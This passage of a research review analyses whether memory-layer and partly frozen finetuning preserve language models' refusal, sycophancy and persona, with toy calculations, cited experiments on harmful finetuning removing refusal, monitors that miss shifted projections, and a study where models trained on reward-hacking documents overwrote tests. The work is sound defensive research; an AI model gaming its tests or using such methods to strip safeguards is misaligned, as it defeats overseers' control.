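| No training | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory in place of three MLPs, KL rule | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Memory beside the MLPs, KL rule | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Memory beside the MLPs, TF-IDF rule | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

Adding memory beside the MLPs caused almost no forgetting, but the model learned about half as much as with LoRA, and with TF-IDF it learned almost nothing. Some of the forgetting may therefore have been avoided because the model learned less. Lin and colleagues compared methods that learned similar amounts, so their results are better evidence that confining learning to memory modules reduces forgetting.

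All three studies measured forgetting as lost knowledge, reasoning or fluency. A model could keep its scores on all of these and still refuse less often or become more sycophantic.

### If dispositions are stored entries

Suppose the memory account is right and the entries behind refusal have narrow keys. If those entries are in the ordinary MLP layers, later training can't change them, so they will match the same inputs and write the same values as before. A new entry adds its content only where its key matches. A model that learns from a reckless medical adviser would therefore become reckless about the medical subjects the adviser covered but stay careful about tax.

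Part of this protection is mathematically guaranteed under both accounts. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, studied a simpler memory with no learned keys, in which the last two or three tokens of text directly determine which rows of a table the model reads. If the model reads no changed row while processing a prompt, every later activation and output is exactly what it was before. The same argument covers learned keys if the keys and everything before the memory layer are frozen.

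The condition applies to the whole conversation, not just the current question. If a user mentions a medicine and asks about tax ten messages later, attention can carry the output of the medicine's slot to the tokens of the tax answer. The longer a conversation runs, the more likely some token has read a changed slot.

The old entries may also be in the table. If the model had memory layers throughout pretraining and post-training, some slots could hold part of its tendency to refuse, and later training could overwrite them. The limit on trained slots applies to each step, not the whole run, so 1,000 steps at 500 slots each could change up to 500,000 slots. In Gupta and colleagues' set-up, each step changes at most 1.4 million of the table's 44 million value parameters, but a full run may change any of them.

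On the memory account, the safest choice is to add an empty table to a finished model, because the table has no old entries to overwrite. Wu's measurements are consistent with this, though they cover only general maths and code problems. Training a table that Qwen3.8 had used since pretraining changed the final activations on these problems by about 21 per cent on average, compared with 6 per cent for an initially empty table in Llama 3-8B. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the table's starting contents may not explain the whole gap.

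### If dispositions are directions

On the direction account, a memory layer can change the residual stream's projection onto the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ even if all the old weights stay frozen and the memory table starts out empty.

The size of the shift is easy to calculate. Let training change the values of a set of slots $T$, each by $\Delta v_i$. Since the keys and all earlier layers are frozen, a prompt reads the same slots with the same weights as before, and the layer's write along $\hat{r}$ changes by

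$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{i \in I(x) \cap T} p_i(x)\,\big(\Delta v_i \cdot \hat{r}\big).$$

The earlier decomposition of a projection into component writes also applies to slots. Each changed slot contributes its read weight times how far its value has moved along the direction, so a slot with zero read weight at a token contributes nothing there.

In the toy model from the start, a memory slot's key determines how widely a change to its value affects refusal. The model refuses when the projection on $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 4. Suppose it has a memory layer that at first writes nothing along this direction, and training changes one slot's value by (−8, −4), a change with projection −8. Any token that reads the slot with weight 0.5 then has its projection lowered by 4. The slot's key could match only mentions of one medicine, or it could match the formatting tokens that end every user message.

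| Prompt | Before training | Narrow slot changed | Broad slot changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request about the medicine | 7.0, refuses | 3.0, answers | 3.0, answers |
| Harmful request about fraud | 5.8, refuses | 5.8, refuses | 1.8, answers |
| Request for a soup recipe | 2.0, answers | 2.0, answers | −2.0, answers |

Both cases make the same change to the value and train the same number of weights. The narrow key limits the damage to one subject, while the broad key removes refusal altogether. With the opposite sign, the broad slot would raise the recipe request to 6.0, and the model would refuse it.

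No single slot has to change much. If a token reads 20 changed slots with a weight of 0.05 each, and each value has moved by −4 along the direction, the projection also falls by 4. Yang and colleagues similarly reduced toxicity through tiny changes to many neurons.

In current memory layers the calculation has an extra step. Berges and colleagues multiply the blended value, number by number, by a gate $g(x)$ that depends on the token, and then apply an output matrix $W_2$. A value's contribution along $\hat{r}$ is therefore

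$$p_i(x)\;\Delta v_i \cdot \big(g(x) \odot W_2 \hat{r}\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The same change to a value can push strongly towards refusal at one token and hardly at all at another. A developer who wants to know a slot's effect on refusal has to measure it on real prompts, as the table of values alone is not enough.

Later layers also respond to what the memory layer writes, and may amplify or cancel it. Wu derives an exact relation for the final activation. If the matrix that scores words is frozen, one word's lead over another changes by the projection of that activation's total drift onto the difference between the two words' output vectors. If "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 3 and this projection is −4, "Sure" now leads by 1. The drift changes the refusal wording only when it eliminates the original lead.

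### Many small updates

A model that learns for months will receive thousands of updates, and the shifts they cause along a direction add up, with opposite shifts cancelling. A hundred updates that each shift the projection by −0.05 lower it by 5 in total, which would take the first harmful prompt in the toy example from 7.0 to 2.0. If the signs of those hundred shifts were random, the total would typically be about 0.5 in either direction.

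Wu trained the table on seven tasks in turn, each on word forms in a different language. On the general maths problems, the changes from successive tasks largely cancelled each other out. The squared size of the final drift was 15 per cent of the sum of the squared changes from each task, compared with 40 to 56 per cent for two ways of using LoRA. Drift reached 25 per cent after the first task and stayed near that level.

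This is encouraging for general abilities, but it describes the activation as a whole. The updates could cancel in most directions and still add up in one. If every new batch contains helpful answers and no refusals, each update might push the model slightly towards compliance, whatever the subject. The direction account then predicts a slow decline in refusal. If refusal consists of narrow stored entries, learning facts about unrelated subjects should not cause this decline.

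### Which slots are broad

A slot's average effect over many prompts is the share of prompts on which the model reads it, times its average read weight on those prompts, times the change in its value along the direction. If the other two factors are equal, a slot read on every prompt has 10,000 times the average effect of a slot read on one prompt in 10,000.

Real tables contain both kinds. In one of Lample and colleagues' million-slot memories, test text used only 26 per cent of the slots, and adding a normalisation step raised this to 80 per cent. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) reports that use was far from uniform even with a training term that encourages the model to spread its reads.

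Each fact seems to use a fairly small set of slots. For each trivia fact, Lin and colleagues collected the slots that the model read on every paraphrase of the fact and also on the question about it. These sets usually contained 100 to 500 slots, and the model often read them at names. For most questions, training far fewer slots was enough for the model to learn the answer.

The same method could be applied directly to refusal to test whether it works the same way. One could collect the slots that the model reads for all requests about poison, tax fraud and stolen passwords, but not for harmless requests. If there are hardly any, any refusal entries in the table must be narrow, whereas many would mean the table has the broad keys that a stored disposition to refuse would need.

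A key that matches only a very specific input can still have broad effects. In Wu's model, each key is an exact run of two or three tokens, but every chat message contains the same formatting tokens, so the model looks up the same rows for them each time. Wu attributes much of the interference between tasks to these rows, because each new task rewrote them. Later tasks moved the final activations by 26 to 62 per cent on test items from earlier tasks, which used the chat format. Activations moved much less on the general maths and code problems, but those problems didn't use the chat format, so this stability is weak evidence that a chat assistant's behaviour would be stable.

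Formatting tokens matter especially for refusal, because Zhao and colleagues found that the decision to refuse is most visible at those tokens. For a persona, the tokens of the answer matter too, because a slot that fires on common words in answers could shift a model's character without being read at the end of the prompt.

### What the ranking rule protects

TF-IDF gives a score of zero to any slot that is used in every background batch, because the logarithm of $(B+1)/(B+1)$ is zero. Training will not update such a slot, however heavily the new data use it, as long as enough other slots have positive scores. The rule thus freezes the slots where updates could do the most general damage, at least if the background resembles the prompts on which the disposition matters.

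The KL rule in Gupta and colleagues' version gives a slot the score $p \log(p/p_0)$, apart from small smoothing terms, where $p$ is the slot's share of the reads in the new batch and $p_0$ is its share in the background. The table shows scores, multiplied by 1,000, for three invented slots under both rules, with 1,000 background batches of web text.

| Slot | Background batches that read it | Share of reads, background / new data | TF-IDF score | KL score |
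|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common syntax | 1,000 | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0 | 8.0 |
| One medicine | 9 | 0.001% / 0.1% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Chat formatting | 9 | 0.001% / 0.3% | 13.8 | 17.1 |

The KL rule ranks the syntax slot above the medicine slot, even though the model reads the syntax slot on all text. It would therefore allow more general drift than TF-IDF here. To explain why their KL version usually lost more trivia knowledge, Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that it keeps selecting the most heavily read slots, which may also hold facts.

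Both rules rank the chat-formatting slot first. The slot looks specific to the new data because web text seldom contains an assistant's formatting tokens, but the model will read the slot in every future conversation. Using conversations as the background text, as Gupta and colleagues did, should fix this if those conversations include the same formatting.

A slot that responds to harmful requests in general would have the same problem. Such requests are rare in web text and in most conversations, so a rule that protects frequently used slots would do little to protect this one. If the new data included security manuals or crime fiction, training might well select it. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of backgrounds, ranking slots against the new trivia data caused more forgetting than ranking them against pretraining text, so the choice of background matters. To protect refusal, a developer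 would presumably need to add refused requests to the background.

### A new fact can change the input to an intact disposition

Both accounts allow a third way for behaviour to change. Suppose a model learns from new documents that a certain solvent is the main ingredient of a nerve agent. It then refuses a request for a large quantity of the solvent, which it would have helped with before, because it now represents the request as harmful. Its tendency to refuse requests that it represents as harmful has not changed. A false document describing a dangerous chemical as a food dye could have the opposite effect.

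Wu's analysis shows why freezing can't prevent this. For a layer with weights $W$ and input $k$, written here as a row vector, the change in output splits exactly into two parts:

$$k'W' - kW = k\,(W' - W) + (k' - k)\,W'.$$

Freezing the layer makes the first part zero, but the second part remains whenever an earlier layer passes on a different input. In Wu's 48-layer model, training changed only a table that the model reads at the second layer. On the maths problems, the drift stayed below 10 per cent up to layer 25 but reached 36 per cent at the last layer, although every weight in between was frozen.

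The same thing can happen with sycophancy. In the earlier condition for keeping an answer, $k - w\,o > 0$, $k$ is the model's preference for its own answer and $w$ is the weight it gives to the user's opinion. Learning a relevant fact can raise $k$. With $w = 1$ and $o = 2$, raising $k$ from 1 to 3 stops the model from deferring to the user. An evaluator who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had become less sycophantic, but $w$ hasn't changed, so the model will defer as readily as before on other questions.

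Asking the model whether a request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues do, can help separate this route from direct drift. After training on the solvent documents, the model should answer that the request is harmful, and its harmfulness representation should have moved. If a model starts to answer dangerous requests but still classifies them as harmful, direct drift along the refusal direction is the more likely cause.

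### Predictions that differ

Both accounts predict that behaviour will not change in a conversation where the model reads no changed memory slot, and both allow new facts to alter behaviour. They differ on what carries a disposition from one topic to another, and therefore on which changes should spread and how a developer could undo them.

The memory column in the table below assumes narrow keys, because broad keys would remove most of the differences. The third row needs careful reading, because blocking direct writes may not be enough. It wasn't enough in Nadaf's experiment with persona directions.

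| Test | If dispositions are narrow stored entries | If dispositions are directions that many components write |
|---|---|---|
| Train an empty table on one subject, with all old weights frozen | Refusal, deference and character change only on prompts close to the training data | They can change on any prompt that reads the changed slots, even on unrelated subjects |
| Predict which behaviour will change | Count the overwritten slots that previously supported it | Add up read weight times movement along the direction, over all changed slots |
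| Remove the part of each value change that lies along the direction | Little effect on how far the new behaviour spreads | Less change in the disposition, with most new facts intact |
| Restore a random half of the changed slots | Old behaviour returns on some subjects and not on others | Roughly half the shift disappears on most affected prompts |
| Add one fixed correcting vector to the stream | Corrects some subjects and disturbs others | Corrects most of the affected prompts at once |
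| Teach thousands of unrelated facts, always in compliant answers | No general trend in refusal | Refusal declines gradually if the small shifts point the same way |

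## What experiments show about learning confined to part of a model

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained a memory layer and then measured refusal, sycophancy or persona. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that freeze some ordinary weights, train the rest and measure refusal. Unlike memory slots, the weights trained in these experiments affect every prompt.

### What the memory tests measured

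The three studies of sparse memory finetuning tested only knowledge, reasoning and fluency. Lin and colleagues used a base model, which had little of an assistant's character to lose. Goyal and colleagues started from a finished chat model, but replacing three of its MLP layers may have changed its refusals before it learned any new facts. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by adding memory beside the MLPs, but they didn't test refusal either.

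Some large models already contain lookup memories of the kind Wu studied, where the last few tokens determine which rows of a table the model reads. The tables in one DeepSeek model hold 196 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) added much smaller tables to two frozen Qwen3 models and trained the tables on news classification or medical exam questions. The models kept 99.4 to 100.1 per cent of their average score on tasks outside the training subject.

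Individual answers changed much more than that average. When the model trained on news answered medical questions, 7.55 per cent of its answers changed, but its accuracy only went from 53.65 to 53.60 per cent because about half of the changes were from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The memory's addition to the residual stream averaged about 0.08 per cent of the stream's length.

Changes in refusal might not cancel in this way, since they could all be towards compliance. Even if they did cancel, the model could have begun to answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, which would change its disposition but not its overall refusal rate. Retained accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model's dispositions are unchanged.

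### How far a stored fact spreads

Cai, Wei and colleagues (*EngramEdit*, 2026) made 2,000 factual edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite by rewriting only rows of the model's lookup memory. Their method writes each fact into the rows for several wordings of it and penalises large changes to rows that the model is likely to read often. The table compares this method with simpler ones.

| What training changed | Success on edited prompt, % | Success on reworded prompt, % | Score on unrelated facts, % |
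|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Rows read at the subject's last token | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Rows read at every token of the prompt | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| Rows chosen and weighted by EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary weights (finetuning) | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |

Training only the rows for the subject hardly affected other facts. Training the rows for every token, which would include common phrases such as "the capital of", lowered the score on unrelated facts by 20 points. The toy example with a narrow and a broad memory slot predicts this pattern for refusal, but the evidence so far covers only facts.

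Cai and colleagues also switched off selected changes after training. Switching off the changes to the rows for one fact removed that fact almost as completely as switching off every change, while switching off changes to the same number of other rows had no effect. Over 92 per cent of the new errors on unrelated questions involved a changed row. Prompts that read no changed row can't produce new errors, so the remaining errors presumably reflect how the researchers counted reads.

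After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks. Its score fell most on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model can read different rows for two such sentences, so an edit may change the representation of one and not the other.

In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) measured how local such a write can be by storing facts about invented users in small base models. Each write changed the residual stream at the trigger, the few tokens that select the row, and the change was exactly zero at every other position. In the largest model, a LoRA adapter trained on one user's facts raised the loss on unrelated text by 1.78 bits per byte, while the table rows raised it by 0.00005. The test sentences seem to have ended at the trigger, so they had no later tokens that could pick up the change through attention, as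 later tokens in a conversation could.

This precision also limits what the model can do with a stored fact. A fact written for one wording carried over to another only if both ended in the same tokens. The model recalled 99.2 per cent of individual facts, but answered only 12.9 per cent of questions that required combining two of them. A disposition has to carry over between wordings and subjects, so a row that stores a refusal for one phrase would hardly count as a disposition unless that phrase appeared in every conversation. Memory layers with learned keys should generalise more widely, because they match keys against the residual stream rather than exact tokens.

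Many products remember their users by storing text outside the model. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three such systems with five model families and found sycophancy rates up to 40 per cent higher than when the model had the conversation itself in its context. They mainly blame the step that extracts notes from a conversation, which keeps users' misconceptions but drops the corrections. In the earlier formula, this would strengthen the opinion signal $o$ without changing the weight $w$ that the model gives it. Slots trained on the same notes could plausibly have the same effect.

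### Freezing the weights behind refusal

If particular weights store refusal, freezing them during later training should protect it. Wei, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They first identified the weights that matter most for safety, a sparse set that *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) puts at about 3 per cent of all parameters. They then froze varying shares of what they call safety-critical neurons and finetuned the model on ordinary instructions, which can weaken safety even though the data are harmless. Freezing prevented this weakening only when they froze more than half of these neurons and finetuned on ten examples. The result fits an earlier hypothesis that finetuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism.

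*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) found more favourable results for freezing whole layers. In four chat models, it identified a block of neighbouring layers that help recognise malicious requests. Freezing that block largely preserved refusal when the researchers finetuned the models on ordinary instructions or on data containing a hidden trigger, but freezing the layers before or after it did not.

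Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested layer freezing against openly harmful data. They finetuned six chat models on up to 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests, and the models almost stopped refusing. They then replaced the damaged model's whole state at one layer with the original model's state. This restored refusal only from a certain depth onwards (layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1-8B). They repeated the training with every layer up to about this depth frozen (the first 18 layers in Llama).

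After training on 100 harmful examples, the partly frozen Llama refused 0 to 1 per cent of harmful requests, down from 92 to 96 per cent. The other five models did little better. In Llama, the depth at which the original state restored refusal moved to layers 27 and 28, well above the frozen part.

The blocks of layers identified in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* failed the same test. With those blocks frozen, refusal in the four models still fell from over 92 per cent to between 0 and 19 per cent, and freezing an equal number of other layers worked about as well. This limits the earlier result but does not contradict it, because the earlier experiments used less harmful training data.

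Freezing changed how the models complied. Across the six models, 30 per cent of responses contained no standard refusal but were still rated safe by a safety classifier, up from 7 per cent. Two-thirds of these responses contained a legal or ethical warning. A test that searched only for phrases such as "I can't help" would have missed the difference.

Freezing also helped when little of the data was harmful. Llama kept refusing after ten harmful examples but not after 25. When 5 per cent of a mixed dataset was harmful, Llama still refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests and learned its intended task. When 15 per cent was harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent. So freezing may protect a model when a few harmful examples get into its training data by accident, but not when users choose the data.

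These results count against the simplest version of the memory account, in which a disposition survives as long as its stored entries do. A memory account could still hold if new entries in the upper layers outweighed the old ones, which the experiments can't rule out. They also don't show what training confined to memory would do. In Lee, Lee and colleagues' experiment, the damage moved to layers that were free to change. If the only trainable part is a memory layer in the middle of the network, all the layers above it are frozen. Any damage would have to come from what the memory slots write, and the frozen layers above would still process it.

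### Facts that change a character

Finetuning on facts can change a model's character even when no training example displays the new character. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described several cases in *Weird Generalization*. After they finetuned GPT-4.1 on outdated names for bird species, it answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 harmless biographical details that together match Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

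Documents about AI systems can have a similar effect. In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in which they trained models on invented documents. Some of these claimed that Anthropic's model Claude exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Models trained on these documents became more sycophantic and sometimes tried to overwrite the tests for their code, even though the documents only described the behaviour and did not demonstrate it.

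Neither study confined learning to memory slots. If learning were confined to them, the nineteenth-century manner should spread to other subjects only if training changed slots that the model also reads on those subjects, such as the slots for formatting tokens. Cai and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts and could have looked for such effects, since learning to state falsehoods might make a model less truthful in general, but they tested knowledge, abilities and fluency, not honesty.

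### Keeping updates off a direction

The direction account suggests a more targeted protection than freezing, which, as *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) points out, limits how well a model can adapt. Training can change a slot's value $v$ freely except along the direction $\hat{r}$ that the developer wants to protect:

$$\Delta v' = \Delta v - (\Delta v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

In the toy model, the harmful slot change was (−8, −4), with a projection of −8 along the refusal direction. Removing the component along that direction leaves (−3.2, 2.4), whose projection is zero, so the change no longer directly reduces refusal.

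It can still do so indirectly. Suppose the memory layer comes just before the neurons, and the last token of a harmful prompt reads the slot with weight 0.625. The slot then adds (−2, 1.5), so the neurons read (0, 3.5) instead of (2, 2). Neuron A stops firing, which removes its contribution of 3.6 to refusal, and neuron B's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.05. The total falls from 7.0 to 3.85, below the threshold of 4, so the model answers. Nadaf's similar restriction may have failed for this reason.

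*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes related constraints for ordinary finetuning. SafeLoRA subtracts the weights of an unaligned version of a model from those of the aligned version and uses the difference to define a safety subspace. If an update differs too much from its projection onto this subspace, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection. SaLoRA instead tries to preserve the model's activations on safety prompts, which could address indirect effects like the one in the toy model. AsFT applies its constraint at every training step.

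All these methods depend on finding the right directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety has a linear subspace of its own. If the paper is right, blocking updates along a supposed safety subspace would also block useful learning, much as removing persona directions did in Nadaf's experiment. There is also evidence that refusal has several partly independent directions. If so, protecting only one would leave the others open to change.

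The important components may also change over time. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the set of components that support refusal in Llama 3-8B during safety training. After several training steps, this set's overlap with the base model's set was only about 0.60, where 1 means the two are identical. A developer who chose which components to protect only once, at release, might later be protecting the wrong ones.

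Lee, Lee and colleagues tested a repair that doesn't require knowing the refusal direction. They broke the weight change from harmful finetuning into separate directions and removed the two largest. This restored refusal in four models whose attention weights had been briefly finetuned. But in Llama 3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training setup weakened the repair, and an attacker who knew about it could defeat it. A detector for unusual weight changes missed most cases where the repair failed.

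### Monitoring projections after each update

Monitoring does not restrict learning. After every update, a developer runs a fixed set of prompts through the model and records the projections of its activations onto the refusal, sycophancy and persona directions. Models currently get their safety training near the end, so little training follows that could undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning after release removes this advantage. If so, checking a model once at release would not be enough.

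A monitor has to record how high the projections are, as well as the gap between harmful and harmless prompts. In the toy model, lowering every projection by 4 moves a harmful prompt from 7.0 to 3.0 and a harmless one from 2.0 to −2.0. The gap is still 5, but the model no longer refuses the harmful prompt.

Lee, Lee and colleagues found much the same in real models. They trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts in the original models, then applied them unchanged after the models had learned from 100 harmful examples. Across 72 measurements, a harmful prompt still scored higher than a harmless one 75 to 99.5 per cent of the time. But the scores had shifted overall, and in 49 of the 72 cases the old cut-off classified at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly. Base models that had never learned to refuse separated the prompts almost as well as the chat models, so good separation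 is little evidence of refusal.

Monitoring needs no extra training, but it covers only directions that researchers have already found. It should therefore only supplement tests of behaviour.

### An experiment that would test the predictions

A decisive experiment would teach the same material to copies of one chat model and store it in a different part of each. Researchers would first add an empty memory layer beside the model's MLPs. They would then train only the memory values in one copy, only the MLP weights in another and only the attention weights in a third. In a fourth, they would train only a single constant vector, to measure how much of each change can be produced without a key. Models often learn less from sparse memory training than from other methods, so researchers should compare the copies when they have learned the material equally well rather than after equal amounts of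 training.

The training data would have to separate the effect of new facts from the effect of the behaviour in the examples:

| Training data | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral facts in plain documents | Does learning facts disturb dispositions at all? |
| The same facts in chats where the assistant always helps | Does repeated compliance weaken refusal? |
| Outdated bird names | Do facts stored in slots change a character? |
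| Giving way to mistaken users about chemistry | Does deference spread to other subjects? |
| Careless advice about cars | Does carelessness spread to other subjects? |

The tests would cover subjects absent from the training data. For refusal, they should include harmless requests that look harmful. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked compliance with harmful requests across three rounds of finetuning, but measured refusal of harmless ones only before the first round and after the last. Both are worth measuring after every round, because a shift along the refusal direction can make the model refuse more or less. For sycophancy, the tests should include some users who are right, so that a model that only became stubborn would not seem improved. For persona, researchers could combine graded answers with the model's position on the Assistant Axis.

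Detecting a fall in refusal as small as 95 to 92 per cent would take about 1,000 prompts per model, assuming an 80 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Comparing answers to the same prompts before and after training would reduce this number and reveal opposite changes that cancel out in the average.

For the memory-trained copy, researchers would sort the test conversations by which changed slots the model reads. If it reads none, its outputs must be identical to those before training, which checks that everything else is frozen. For the other conversations, they would multiply each changed slot's read weight by its movement along each direction, add up the results, and compare the total with the observed change in projection and behaviour.

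Suppose a model is trained on careless advice about cars. If its tax answers also become careless, and the change follows these totals, that would support the direction account. If its tax answers stay careful even where the totals predict a large change, that would support narrow stored entries.

This experiment would show how a newly learned disposition spreads, but not where post-training stored the original ones. To find that out, researchers could repeat it with a model that had its memory layer throughout post-training. If the same lessons damaged refusal more in this model than in the one whose table started empty, even when the new writes along the refusal direction were equally large, then training had probably overwritten slots that held part of the original refusal.
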